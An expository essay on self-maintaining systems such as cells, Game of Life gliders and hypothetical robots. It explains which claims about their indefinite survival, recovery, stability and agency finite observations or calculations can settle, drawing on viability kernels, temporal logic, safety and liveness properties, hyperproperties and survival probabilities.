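# Finite tests of agency and long-run stability in self-maintaining systems

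## What are self-maintaining systems, and which of their properties concern unbounded time?

A self-maintaining system is one whose own activity maintains the conditions it needs to keep existing. A living cell is the standard example. Its metabolism makes the nucleotides, proteins and lipids that go into its enzymes and membrane, and without enzymes and a membrane there would be no metabolism. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such self-production autopoiesis. Candle flames and hurricanes also hold a shape for as long as energy flows through them, but *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that organisms go further, because each constraint that channels matter and energy in an organism is produced by other constraints in the same organism and helps to produce at least one other.

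A much simpler example comes from the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of squares that are each either on or off. All the squares update together by one rule: a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. The glider is a pattern of five "on" squares. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) describes how it returns to its own form after four steps, shifted in space. The pattern moves although the squares do not, and it lasts because the squares that are on at one step cause the right ones to be on at the next. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer tested the glider and two other Life patterns against Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis, which require a closed network of processes and a boundary. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020)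 reports that all three met the conditions.

Machines could also be self-maintaining, such as a robot that charges its own battery and uses part of the charge to replace worn parts. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define an autonomous agent as a system far from equilibrium that actively maintains its own existence, and they allow that a robot could in principle be one. Such a robot is still mostly hypothetical. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) lists self-repair and self-maintenance as a milestone that no artificial self-reproducer had yet reached.

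### States, runs and the limits of life

A state is a description of the system and the relevant parts of its surroundings at one moment. The robot's state might consist of its battery charge and the wear on each part. A run is one sequence of states that the system passes through, and the horizon is the number of steps or length of time over which someone observes it.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, described being alive in terms of what he called essential variables, the physiological quantities most closely tied to survival. Di Paolo (2006) gives body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples. An organism is alive while these stay within certain limits. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby made this idea exact using the example of a mouse. If the mouse always survives an operation that changes its state, then the operation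 turns every state in which the mouse is alive into a state in which it is still alive. Survival is therefore equivalent to the stability of a set of states, and a theorem about either holds for the other. Later writers call this set the viability region.

McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, work through a model cell small enough to draw on paper. It holds two kinds of molecule, with concentrations a and b. Each speeds up the making of the other from a food that never runs out, and both decay. With their parameter values filled in, the concentrations change at these rates:

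da/dt = 1.12 · b³/(64 + b³) − 0.05 · a

db/dt = 0.24 · a³/(64 + a³) − 0.05 · b

The cell dies if either concentration drops below 0.1, and it bursts if their sum exceeds 20. The viability region is a triangle in the plane of a and b.

### Alive for ever, or alive for now

Being inside the region says only that the cell is alive at this moment. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, therefore divide the living states in two. A state is asymptotically viable if the run that starts from it never leaves the region, however long it goes on. It is transiently viable if the run leaves at some finite time. (For a system that can choose its actions, the viability kernel plays a similar part: it contains the states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in the region for ever.)

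The usual way to predict a system's fate is to look for its attractor, the state or cycle of states into which nearby runs settle. McShaffrey and colleagues show that knowing where the attractor lies is sometimes not enough. If it lies inside the region and all motion along the boundary points inward, every living state is asymptotically viable. Their example is the bacterium *E. coli* regulating its metabolism at a reasonable temperature with glucose available. If the attractor lies outside the region, the system dies on its way there from every starting state. Yeast that has glucose but none of the other nutrients it needs for growth, for example, poisons itself with reactive oxygen. But an attractor can also lie inside the region while some of the paths to it pass outside. The system then survives from some starting states and dies from others, although every one of them would lead to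 the same healthy equilibrium if the system could not die. They compare this to moderate DNA damage, from which a cell may or may not recover.

The two-molecule cell is of this mixed kind. Its attractor is at a = 13.8 and b = 4.7, a total of 18.5, not far below the bursting point of 20. A cell that starts at a = 14 and b = 5.9, a total of 19.9, is alive and quite close to the attractor. But a grows faster than b shrinks, and the total passes 20 a little more than one time unit later. To find the line between such cells and the safe ones, McShaffrey and Beer look for the point on the boundary where the motion runs exactly along it, then follow the equations backward in time from there. The resulting curve, which they call a mortality manifold, separates survivors from cells that burst. A different curve separates survivors from cells that start with too little of both molecules and run down.

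Before doing this, they had mapped the fates of a million starting points by brute force, simulating each for up to 800 time units and treating survival to the end as a sign of asymptotic viability. Strictly, such a simulation shows survival only for 800 time units. In this model it is a small step to infer indefinite survival, because the equations are known, both molecules decay on a scale of about 20 time units, and there is an attractor for the survivors to approach. Only a starting point almost exactly on a dividing curve could still be undecided at the end.

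Their next model, in which the cell can also move along a line between two food sources, shows a different weakness of simulation. The sweep covered a million starting points at each of nine positions, for 200 time units each. It missed two thin regions of doomed states beside the lower limits, which only the backward calculation revealed. The spacing of the starting points mattered more here than the time horizon, because a region thinner than the grid spacing can fall between the points.

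All this assumes that chance plays no part. If noise can carry the system to the boundary from anywhere in the region, a large enough disturbance will eventually do so. McShaffrey and Beer therefore say that in a stochastic model the whole region is transiently viable, and that the sensible question is how lifespans are distributed. Few, if any, real cells or robots are free of noise, so the claim that one will survive forever is often false. The claims worth testing are about how long it will survive, or how likely it is to survive for a given time.

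### Who draws the boundary

The modellers chose the limits 0.1 and 20 themselves. McShaffrey and colleagues call such a boundary extrinsic, and note that laboratory biology mostly works the same way, since experimenters measure indicators of death and not death itself. Biologists still dispute when a cell dies during necrosis, which involves metabolic collapse, swelling, rupture and calcification. Every claim that a system "stays alive" depends on a decision about where to put the boundary. If the model cell's bursting limit is lowered from 20 to 18, its attractor lies outside the living region, and almost every living state eventually leads to death. The only exceptions lie exactly on the curve that, with the limit at 20, separated the cells that survive from those that run down. From there the cell approaches an unstable equilibrium inside the region, and the slightest push to either side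 would lead to death.

An intrinsic boundary follows from how the system itself works. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derived one for the glider in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024). They treated each application of the Life rule to a square and its neighbours as a process that switches the square on, switches it off or leaves it unchanged. Then they traced which processes create the conditions that others need, in every environment a glider can survive. This gave a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links, from which they recovered the sixteen forms a glider can take and the surroundings that let one form change into another.

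That was enough to sort every possible arrangement of the 78 squares that make up a glider and the two layers around it. About 1.4 × 10¹⁷ arrangements have a glider at the centre. About 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of these, roughly one in 790, still have a glider one step later. Those that do form the interior of the viability region, and the rest form its boundary. The ratio counts every arrangement equally, and most arrangements crowd the glider with debris, so it doesn't estimate a glider's chances in practice.

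"Interior" means only that the glider survives one more step, which is a much weaker claim than "asymptotically viable". Squares further out can change the surroundings, so a glider in the interior now may be on the boundary at the next step. To learn whether it survives for ever, one would have to include the whole environment in the state. The derivation also still depends partly on the observer. Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone as soon as anything disrupts its organisation, and they point out that the region would be different if a glider that re-formed immediately afterwards counted as a survivor.

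### Four claims without an end date

Once the viability region is fixed, several kinds of claims about a self-maintaining system have no time limit. The simplest is that the system never leaves this region. A single exit at any future time would make that claim false.

Another such property is that the system always recovers from damage. After each disturbance of a specified kind, the system must eventually return to its normal range, with no deadline for doing so. This claim means little until someone specifies which disturbances count, since a glider, for example, recovers from hardly any.

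A system's behaviour can also settle, meaning that from some time onward it stays in one regime, which may be a fixed state or a repeating cycle. Ashby thought this was close to a law of nature, and wrote that all isolated systems with determinate rules go towards equilibrium. Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, calls that an overstatement, because some chaotic systems move through nearly all the states open to them and never settle. Settling also differs from surviving, since the yeast cell is moving towards an equilibrium that it will reach only after it has died.

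The last claim is that the system keeps the power to affect its surroundings. A robot with a full battery and a seized motor is intact by most measures but can do nothing. This claim involves agency, which in its simplest sense means making a difference through one's own actions. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish agency from mere persistence because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. In their account, agency begins when a self-maintaining system also adjusts its interactions with the environment in light of possible futures. That definition is demanding, and others require less, but persistence alone seems too weak a criterion, since a rock also persists.

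Persistence concerns only the future that happens, but judging whether an action made a difference requires comparing that future with one in which the system acted otherwise. Kolchinsky and Wolpert make a related comparison to measure what a system knows about its environment. They scramble the correlations between the two and ask how much worse the system fares after a chosen time. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no more in a year than they would have anyway, and hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean are much the same an hour later. But birds that have hidden food and are then put in a random part of the forest cannot find it, and more of them die. An ordinary record of a run shows only what happened, so measures of agency such as empowerment need a model or further experiments to supply the alternatives. They also cover only a limited time.

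### What a test of N steps leaves open

Artificial life researchers have to stop their simulations at some point, and careful ones report when they did. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) describe a grid in which every living square has its own small neural network, and a dead square can come to life only by acquiring a mutated copy of a living neighbour's network. They call a configuration persistent if living squares remain in all five of its runs for all 1,000 generations, and self-maintaining if the number of living squares also stays within a bounded range after the initial growth. Twenty of the 24 configurations passed, and the other four died out within the first few tens of generations.

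This claim is clear and checkable for 1,000 generations, but the words "persistent" and "self-maintaining" suggest that it holds for longer. Jain and colleagues estimate that, at a setting shared by half of the configurations, accumulated mutations drive the networks to the extremes of their range after roughly 1,000 generations, about when the runs end. They offer this estimate to explain a loss of variety in shorter runs with more mutation, not as a measurement. It does not imply that the population would die, but it does mean that generation 2,000 could look quite unlike generation 900.

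The robot example shows the same difficulty without any estimates. Suppose two robots each replace one worn part a day. The first makes its spare parts from scrap it collects, and the second takes them from a store of 10,000. An observer who records charge and wear will get the same readings from both for 27 years, until the second runs out of parts and begins to break down. A 30-year test would tell these two apart, but it would not tell the first from a robot that started with 20,000 parts in store.

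A record of a system staying in the viability region for N steps is compatible with failure at any later step and with no failure at all. To rule out any of these outcomes, we need to know more about the system, such as the rule it follows or the number of parts in the store.

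## Which claims about an endless run can a finite observation settle?

Computer scientists met this problem in programs that should run without end, such as operating systems. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A cell that dies can be treated the same way, since it is dead at every later step. A claim about a run is then represented by the set of infinite runs for which it is true. For example, "the cell never dies" is represented by the set of runs that contain no dead state. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call such a set a property. They say a system has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

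An observer sees only the beginning of a run, but that can be enough to settle some claims about the whole run. For example, once the cell has died, the claim that it never dies is false however the run continues. A beginning is definitive for a claim if the claim holds in all of its infinite continuations or in none of them. The term comes from *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026), which uses "definitive prefix" for a beginning that makes a property inevitable and treats a refutation as a definitive prefix of the opposite property.

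### Three verdicts

The usual language for such claims is linear-time temporal logic, or LTL, which adds words like "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In standard LTL every formula is either true or false of an infinite run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart adapted the logic to finite beginnings in a variant named LTL3, which has three verdicts:

- true, if every infinite continuation of the beginning satisfies the formula;
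- false, if every infinite continuation violates it;
- undetermined, if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

A verdict of true or false is final. The claim that a cell never dies is "undetermined" after ten steps of survival and still "undetermined" after ten billion, because the verdict does not express a degree of doubt. Amjad and colleagues regard "undetermined" as the absence of a truth value, not as a third truth value.

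Verdicts from a finite observation don't combine the way truth values do. Before a robot takes its first step, "the robot is at its charger at some time" is undetermined, and so is "the robot is away from its charger at some time". But it is already settled that at least one of these claims is true, because at the first step the robot must be either at its charger or away from it. An observer who checks a compound claim part by part can therefore miss a verdict on the whole claim.

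LTL3 also counts every sequence of states as a possible continuation, including those the system could never produce. An observer with a trustworthy model of the system can rule some of them out, and Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an example where this is enough to confirm that no error will ever occur. Without such a model, whether a finite observation can settle a claim depends only on the claim's form.

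### Safety, guarantee and liveness

A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo it, so a finite beginning of the run is enough to refute the claim.

A guarantee property is a claim that something happens at least once, and every run that satisfies the claim has a finite beginning that proves it. The denial of a safety property is a guarantee property, and vice versa.

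Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as a claim that no finite beginning can refute, because every beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. The "good thing" that a liveness property requires need not be desirable. For example, "the cell dies at some time" is a liveness property, since death remains possible after any stretch of survival. It is also a guarantee property, since one death proves it.

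Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any claim P, let S be the set of runs with no beginning that refutes P, and let L be the set of runs that either satisfy P or have a beginning that refutes it. A run in both S and L must satisfy P, and every run that satisfies P is in both. S is a safety property because any run outside it has a beginning that refutes P, and no continuation of that beginning is in S. L is a liveness property because every beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning refutes P, all its continuations are in L. If it does not, at least one continuation satisfies P and is therefore in L.

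For example, the claim that a robot stays intact until it has built a copy of itself has a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part is that the robot doesn't break before it has built a copy, and the liveness part is that it eventually builds one. A breakdown before the first copy refutes the claim, and a copy finished before any breakdown proves it. If the robot stays intact forever without building a copy, the claim is false, but no finite record can show this.

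A finite observation can refute a claim only by refuting its safety part, S. For a pure liveness property, S contains every run, so no finite observation can refute it. The way a claim is split matters, though, because Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two possible states. Two claims that no finite observation could refute separately may therefore be refutable together. For example, "the robot ends up at its charger for good" and "the robot ends up away from its charger for good" are each compatible with any beginning, but they contradict each other.

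### When a monitor is worth running

A monitor is a program that checks a run step by step and reports a verdict if it reaches one. A property is monitorable if a monitor for it can be useful, but researchers disagree about how useful the monitor must be. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) describes a spectrum of requirements, with weaker requirements allowing more properties to count as monitorable.

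The strictest requirement is that every run eventually gets a verdict. Amjad and colleagues show that the properties that meet it are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. If the system has finitely many possible states, these are the claims about its first N steps, for some fixed N. For example, Jain, Reimers and Nichele tested whether living squares remained in their neural cellular automata for 1,000 generations, and observing those 1,000 generations settles the claim.

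Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use a weaker definition, under which a property is monitorable if, after every finite beginning of a run, some finite continuation would settle whether the property holds, even though the actual run may never settle it. All safety and guarantee properties meet this definition, as do all finite combinations of them with "and", "or" and "not".

A still weaker standard requires only that some finite beginning of a run yield a verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, consider the claim that either event A comes first and event B follows at some time, or event C comes first and event D happens infinitely often. If the run opens with A, the monitor may still observe B and confirm the claim. If it opens with C, no verdict is possible. Ferrando and Cardoso build monitors that recognise when this has happened and stop, which would free computing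 power on, say, a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. A researcher testing for long-run stability could use the same signal to tell when a longer run will not help.

Some claims about an endless run can be neither proved nor refuted by a finite record of any length. Amjad and colleagues use the requirement that a system eventually acknowledges every request. The claim that a system eventually recovers from every instance of damage has the same form. Whatever has happened so far, the system could later suffer damage that it never repairs, or it could repair all damage promptly from then on.

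### Five claims about survival and stability

The table applies these definitions to five claims about a self-maintaining system, with every sequence of states allowed as a continuation.

| Claim | Can a finite observation prove it? | Can a finite observation refute it? | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never dies | No: it could die at the next step | Yes: one death is enough | Safety |
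| It dies at some time | Yes: one death is enough | No: death could still come | Guarantee, and also liveness |
| It repairs every damage within k steps | No: it could fail to repair the next damage | Yes: one damage that persists for more than k steps | Safety |
| It recovers infinitely often | No: the latest recovery could be the last | No: endless recoveries could still follow | Liveness |
| It is eventually always stable | No: instability could return | No: permanent stability could begin at the next step | Liveness |

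These verdicts concern a single run, so they settle only some claims about the whole system. If one robot of a certain design dies, the claim that robots of this design never die is false. Its death does not prove that they all eventually die, because another robot of the same design might run forever.

The repair claim can be refuted only because it specifies a number of steps. No finite observation can settle the weaker claim that there is some number of steps within which the system repairs every damage. Every finite record has a longest repair time. The claim is true if no later repair takes longer than that, and false if repairs take longer and longer without limit.

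"Recovers infinitely often" is difficult for another reason. It is true only if the system recovers at least once, at least twice, and so on for every number. Each of these is a guarantee property, so observers can prove it once they have seen enough recoveries, but no finite observation can prove them all.

An argument from Aceto and colleagues shows that no monitor can give a verdict on "eventually always stable" without risking a mistake. Their argument concerns the claim that some event occurs only finitely often, and the event can be a moment of instability. If a monitor declares the claim true after some finite beginning, the run could continue with nothing but instability, which would make the claim false. If it declares the claim false, the run could continue without any more instability, which would make the claim true because the beginning contains only finitely many unstable moments.

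The one practical exception is death, if it is permanent. Observing a death then refutes "recovers infinitely often", and it also proves "eventually always stable" if a dead system counts as stable. Strictly, both conclusions depend on knowing that the system cannot revive, which the observation alone does not show. While the system is alive, a finite observation can settle neither claim.

Similar limits apply to numerical measures of stability. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, consider how long a computer takes to grant requests, and the same reasoning applies to repair times. A single eleven-step repair refutes the claim that the longest repair time is at most ten steps, and a single two-step repair refutes the claim that the shortest is at least three. But no finite record can refute a claim that the long-run average is above or below some value,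 even if the average has been steady so far, because a long enough future outweighs any past.

### Why one run cannot show agency

Each claim so far has been true or false of a single run, but claims about agency are not. Suppose a robot presses a switch and a lamp comes on. In one workshop, a wire connects the switch to the lamp. In another, the switch does nothing, and a timer happens to turn the lamp on at that moment. If the record covers the robot, the switch and the lamp but not the wiring, the two runs can be identical, even if they go on forever. Any set of runs that contains one then contains the other, even though the robot made a difference only in the workshop with the wire.

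Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of such claims. They represent a system as the set of all its possible runs. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it is true or false of the system as a whole. One of their main examples is noninterference, a computer security requirement that commands from users with a high clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance see. A run is acceptable only if the system also has a run without the high-clearance users' commands that looks the same to the low-clearance users.

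Agency in its simplest sense is roughly the denial of noninterference. It requires at least two possible runs that start alike, with surroundings that follow the same rules, in which the system acts differently and the outcome differs as a result.

To gather evidence about hyperproperties, Clarkson and Schneider let the observer restart the system as often as desired, so an observation is a finite set of finite beginnings of runs. They call a hyperproperty k-safety if at most k beginnings are always enough to expose a violation. An example with k = 2 is the requirement that runs which look alike to low-clearance users at the start continue to look alike to them, since two runs that start alike and then visibly diverge refute it. If the workshop is deterministic, two short runs can also refute the claim that pressing the switch never affects the lamp, which a single endless run cannot do.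 The robot presses the switch in one run and leaves it alone in the other, with everything else the same at the start, and the lamp comes on only when the robot presses.

But the experimenter has to arrange the second run. A deterministic robot in a fixed setting does the same thing after every restart, so the experimenter must make it act differently or work out from a model what would have happened. In software this is often easy. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) describes monitors that watch a fixed number of runs side by side, and others that process runs one after another. This is harder with cells, because nobody can restart a cell exactly and no two cells begin in the same state. A difference in outcome may then have nothing to do with the action, so the experimenter has to compare averages over many runs. Finite evidence about averages is again inconclusive in the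 strict sense. Clarkson and Schneider show this for a limit on the mean response time over all executions of a system. However slow the observed runs are, the system could have other runs with enough quick responses to bring the mean below the limit.

Ruling agency out is also harder than demonstrating it. If a robot has tried a hundred actions and the lamp has stayed off, the next action might still turn it on. Trials can exhaust the possibilities only if the system is deterministic, the horizon is fixed and the experimenter has a complete, finite list of actions. Even then, they cover only one starting state. No finite experiment can prove that a system will always be able to affect its surroundings, because that would require a suitable pair of runs from every future moment.

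It is similarly hard to settle whether a state belongs to the viability kernel. A state may belong to the kernel even if a run from it ends in death, because other actions might have kept the system alive.

### Verdicts that are right in the limit

LTL3 gives so few verdicts because each one has to be final. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also proposed a variant, RV-LTL, which gives a provisional verdict wherever LTL3 gives none, by treating the run as if it had ended at the last observed state. Amjad and colleagues illustrate a weakness of this approach with a light that goes on and off at alternate steps. The light is on infinitely often, but the provisional verdict on that claim is "true" whenever the last observed state is on and "false" whenever it is off, so observing one more step reverses the verdict. For a robot that keeps running down and recovering, the verdict would likewise depend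 on when observation stopped.

Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, provides a standard for judging provisional verdicts. A method gives a "yes" or "no" after every step and may change its answer later. It is right in the limit if all its answers after some step are correct, whether or not anyone knows when that step has come.

A good method for judging the claim "the system never dies" is to guess "yes" while the system lives and "no" once it has died. On every possible run, the guess changes at most once and ends up correct. If the system is immortal, the guess is correct from the first step, although the observer never has proof.

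The claim that a system is "eventually always stable" is harder to settle. A natural method is to guess "yes" whenever the system is stable at the current step and "no" whenever it is not. If the claim is true, the guesses eventually become "yes" and stay that way. If it is false, "no" recurs forever, but "yes" may too, so the guesses may never converge.

No method converges to the truth on every run about the claim that a system eventually becomes stable and remains so. Suppose one did, and let an adversary choose the system's states. The adversary keeps the system stable until the method outputs "yes", which it must do because the claim would be true if the stability lasted. The adversary then keeps the system unstable until the method outputs "no", which it must do because the claim would be false if the instability lasted. If the adversary repeats these two steps forever, the system is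 unstable infinitely often, so the claim is false, but the method outputs "yes" infinitely often and never converges to "no".

The reverse holds for "recovers infinitely often". A method that guesses "yes" at every step with a recovery and "no" at all others will settle on "no" if recoveries stop. If they continue, it may switch back and forth forever, as RV-LTL does with the flashing light. A better rule exists for that particular light, but the adversary's argument shows that every rule fails to settle on some run.

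Convergence in the limit is a weak standard. The usual objection is that it places no restriction on what a method does in any finite time. A method can ignore the system and answer "yes" for the first million steps, and still be right in the limit. One reply is to prefer methods that change their answers less often. For "never dies", a method that starts with "no" and switches to "yes" after 1,000 steps of survival may have to switch back if the system dies, while a method that starts with "yes" needs at most one change. This preference excludes some arbitrary methods, but it doesn't establish when the answer will be correct or how likely it is to be correct now.

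With the right assumption about the system, an observer can determine in the limit whether the robot's recoveries continue forever. Suppose the observer knows that the recoveries either stop for good or continue with gaps that never exceed some unknown limit. The observer guesses "yes" until a set number of steps pass without a recovery, then switches to "no". If another recovery occurs, the observer returns to "yes" and waits one step longer before the next "no". If recoveries stop, the guess settles on "no". If they continue, eventually no later gap reaches the waiting time, and the guess stays at "yes". But the observer cannot get the assumption from the record, because no finite observation can show that the gaps have a limit.

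## When can a finite calculation prove a claim about all time?

The rule by which a system changes is the same at every step, so an observer who knows the rule can use facts about single steps to prove a claim about every later step. A certificate is a finite object, such as a set of states, that makes such a proof possible. Checking it takes a finite number of operations, and if the check succeeds, the claim holds for all time in the model.

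### Finding the viability kernel

Suppose an animal has an energy store that holds from 0 to 4 units, and it dies at 0. At each step it either idles, which uses one unit, or feeds, which fills the store to 4. Feeding takes strength, so the animal can feed only when it has at least 3 units. From which starting levels can it live forever?

These levels make up the viability kernel. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) also defines the kernel by endless survival, then gives a second description that refers only to single steps. It calls a set of living states a viability domain if from each of its states some action leads back into the set. A system that starts in a viability domain can stay there forever by choosing such an action every time. The union of viability domains is again a viability domain, so there is a largest one, which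 is the kernel. Mathematicians call the kernel a greatest fixed point because deleting every state that has no action leading back into it changes nothing, and no larger set of living states has this property.

The same deletion, repeated, finds the kernel. It starts from the set of all living states:

1. The set is {1, 2, 3, 4}. At level 1 the animal can only idle, which kills it, so 1 goes.
2. The set is {2, 3, 4}. At level 2 the animal can only idle, which takes it to 1, and 1 is no longer in the set. So 2 goes.
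3. The set is {3, 4}. From either level the animal can feed and reach 4. Nothing goes, and the algorithm stops.

An animal at level 2 passes a one-step test, because it is still alive one step later. It is doomed all the same.

After T rounds, the states that remain are exactly those from which the system can survive T steps. A system that can survive forever can also survive T steps, so this set contains the whole kernel. If the calculation stops early, it proves that the system cannot survive forever from the deleted states, but not that it can from any remaining state, since a later round might delete that state.

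Unlike an observation, though, the calculation can finish. Once a round deletes nothing, no later round will delete anything, and the remaining set is a viability domain and therefore the kernel. Tsiokos (2026) points out in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* that a finite model needs at most as many rounds as it has states, because every round except the last must delete at least one state. Some models need nearly that many. If the store held 100 units and the animal could feed only at level 99 or above, the algorithm would delete one level per round for 98 rounds. An animal at level 98 would survive 97 steps and die on the 98th.

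In other models, a short test is almost as good as the full calculation. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) studies two models of a running robot as a mass on a springy leg. The robot sets its leg's landing angle at the top of each hop. Heim and Spröwitz computed the outcome for an 800 by 800 grid of hopping heights and angles, then deleted, in rounds, the combinations that led to a later fall. Apart from unusual cases, almost every combination that avoided an immediate fall also left the robot a way to avoid falling later. But they had to finish the calculation to establish this, because the first round looks much the same whether later rounds delete nothing or everything.

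### Models with infinitely many states

Biomass, position and chemical concentration vary continuously, so most realistic models have infinitely many states, but the algorithm can still stop. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues consider a fishery off Peru with two species, anchovy and hake. Every year, each stock must stay above its minimum and each catch must reach its minimum. If neither stock declines when both are at their minimum and fishers take only the minimum catches, the algorithm stops after one round. A state is then in the kernel if and only if minimum catches would leave both stocks above their minimum one year later.

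The proof describes a strategy that works from any state passing the one-year test. The fishers increase their catches until each stock falls exactly to its minimum. At those levels, the minimum catches would not make the stocks decline, so the fishers can take at least that much every year and keep both stocks steady. This shows that the required catches can continue forever in the model, though nobody would recommend running a fishery this way.

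In other cases even infinitely many rounds are not enough. Suppose a robot chooses a battery of any finite size once, at the start, and then uses one unit of charge per step until it stops. For every T it could choose a battery that lasts longer than T steps, so no round deletes its starting state, even though every battery eventually runs out. This example depends on the unlimited choice of batteries. If the system has only finitely many actions in each state and each action has one outcome, a state that survives every round belongs to the kernel, although the rounds may never end. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback control*, studied how n-step survival relates to endless survival in systems with uncertain disturbances.

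For most continuous models, programmers replace the states with a finite grid. As *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) explains, a computer cannot carry out the algorithm on arbitrary sets, but on a finite grid the algorithm ends after finitely many rounds. It then finds the kernel of the grid model. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes a standard method of this kind, due to Patrick Saint-Pierre. The result generally includes some points outside the true kernel, so the method can label a doomed state as safe, though the proportion of such points falls as the grid gets finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns of this and offers a method that errs only towards caution, whatever the grid spacing.

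The amount of computation required is another limit. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. According to Heim and Spröwitz, more efficient algorithms exist for particular classes of systems, but they generally reach only six to ten dimensions.

### If feeding can fail

So far each action has had only one possible outcome. Suppose instead that the animal's attempts to feed sometimes fail, and that a failed attempt uses up one unit, just as idling does. Tsiokos uses a definition of the kernel in which a state stays in the set only if some action keeps the system in the set under every possible outcome, however improbable.

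The first two rounds again leave {3, 4}. But at level 3, both idling and a failed attempt lead to 2, so 3 is removed. At level 4, both lead to 3, so 4 is removed too, and the kernel is empty. The calculation doesn't use the probability of failure, so the kernel is empty whether one attempt in two fails or one in a billion. The result depends on whether failures can build up. If a failed attempt left the level unchanged, the animal could try again, and the kernel would still be {3, 4}.

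Tsiokos calculated such kernels for a simulated agent that moves around a ring, suffers random damage and uses units from a budget to repair itself. A state counted as safe if the agent was undamaged and had at least one budget unit left. Across 64 combinations of damage rate and units needed per repair, the kernel ranged from 56 states to none. The kernel could contain any states despite random damage only because repair in this model always works when the agent has enough units left.

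If the kernel is empty, nothing can guarantee the animal's survival, but the animal may still be likely to live for a very long time if failures are rare.

### The probability of surviving for ever

When no guarantee is possible, one can still study the probability of surviving for ever. Tkachev and Abate do this in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, for systems whose next state depends only on the present state and chance. The probability of surviving n + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of surviving n steps from there. A computer can therefore calculate these probabilities one step at a time, starting from n = 0. They never increase with n, and their limit is the probability of surviving for ever, so each is only an upper bound on that limit. A system can have a 0.999 probability of surviving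 a million steps and still have zero probability of surviving for ever.

A calculation over a few steps can sometimes prove that the probability of survival tends to zero. Suppose that even a system starting in the best state has a probability of at most ρ of surviving m steps, where ρ is less than 1. If it survives, its probability of surviving the next m steps is again at most ρ, so its probability of surviving k such blocks is at most ρᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. If the animal's attempts to feed fail one time in ten and it feeds whenever it can, its quickest death from level 4 takes two failures and two idle steps. Here m is 4 and ρ is 0.99, so a four-step calculation proves that the animal will eventually die.

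This argument fails if the living states include an absorbing set, which is a set the system cannot leave. Tkachev and Abate show that otherwise the system is certain to leave the set of living states eventually, wherever it starts, provided that set is closed and bounded and the chances of moving to each next state vary continuously with the present one. Models with finitely many living states always meet these conditions. In these models, apart from runs with total probability zero, the system survives for ever only by reaching the largest absorbing set. The probability of reaching that set within any finite number of steps is therefore a lower bound on the probability of surviving for ever.

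Suppose, for example, that each attempt to feed has a 1 percent chance of leading the animal to a refuge with a permanent supply of food. It has an 89 percent chance of an ordinary meal and a 10 percent chance of failure. The refuge is absorbing. Let a be the probability of ever reaching it from level 4, and b the probability from level 3. From level 2 the probability is zero. Then

a = 0.01 + 0.89a + 0.10b

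b = 0.01 + 0.89a

Solving the two linear equations gives a = 11/21, or about 52 percent, and b = 10/21, or about 48 percent. These are exact probabilities over an endless future. A larger finite model needs more equations, but at most one for each state.

A step-by-step calculation approaches the same answer from below and above. After 100 steps, an animal that started at level 4 has a 45 percent chance of having reached the refuge and a 60 percent chance of being alive, whether in the refuge or outside it. Its chance of living for ever lies between these two figures, which differ by the probability that it is alive but outside the refuge. The argument with blocks of m steps shows that this gap shrinks to zero, and after 500 steps it is below 0.01 percent.

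Continuous models can be more delicate. In one of Tkachev and Abate's examples, a number is multiplied by a random factor at every step, and survival means staying between −1 and 1. Only zero is absorbing. If the factor follows a standard normal distribution, the number tends to shrink, so a run that starts near zero has a good chance of staying in the region forever, approaching zero without reaching it. Doubling this factor makes the number tend to grow, and every run that does not start at zero eventually leaves. In a more complicated example with two variables, the calculation took 24 hours on an ordinary computer and gave survival probabilities with a guaranteed error bound of about 0.2. Finer grids and more steps would reduce the error but require more computation.

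*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to systems that choose their actions. Its example is an electricity network in which two towns with wind farms and energy stores share a nuclear plant. The operator chooses the plant's output and how to divide it between the towns, and the aim is to find the choices that make the desired outcome most likely.

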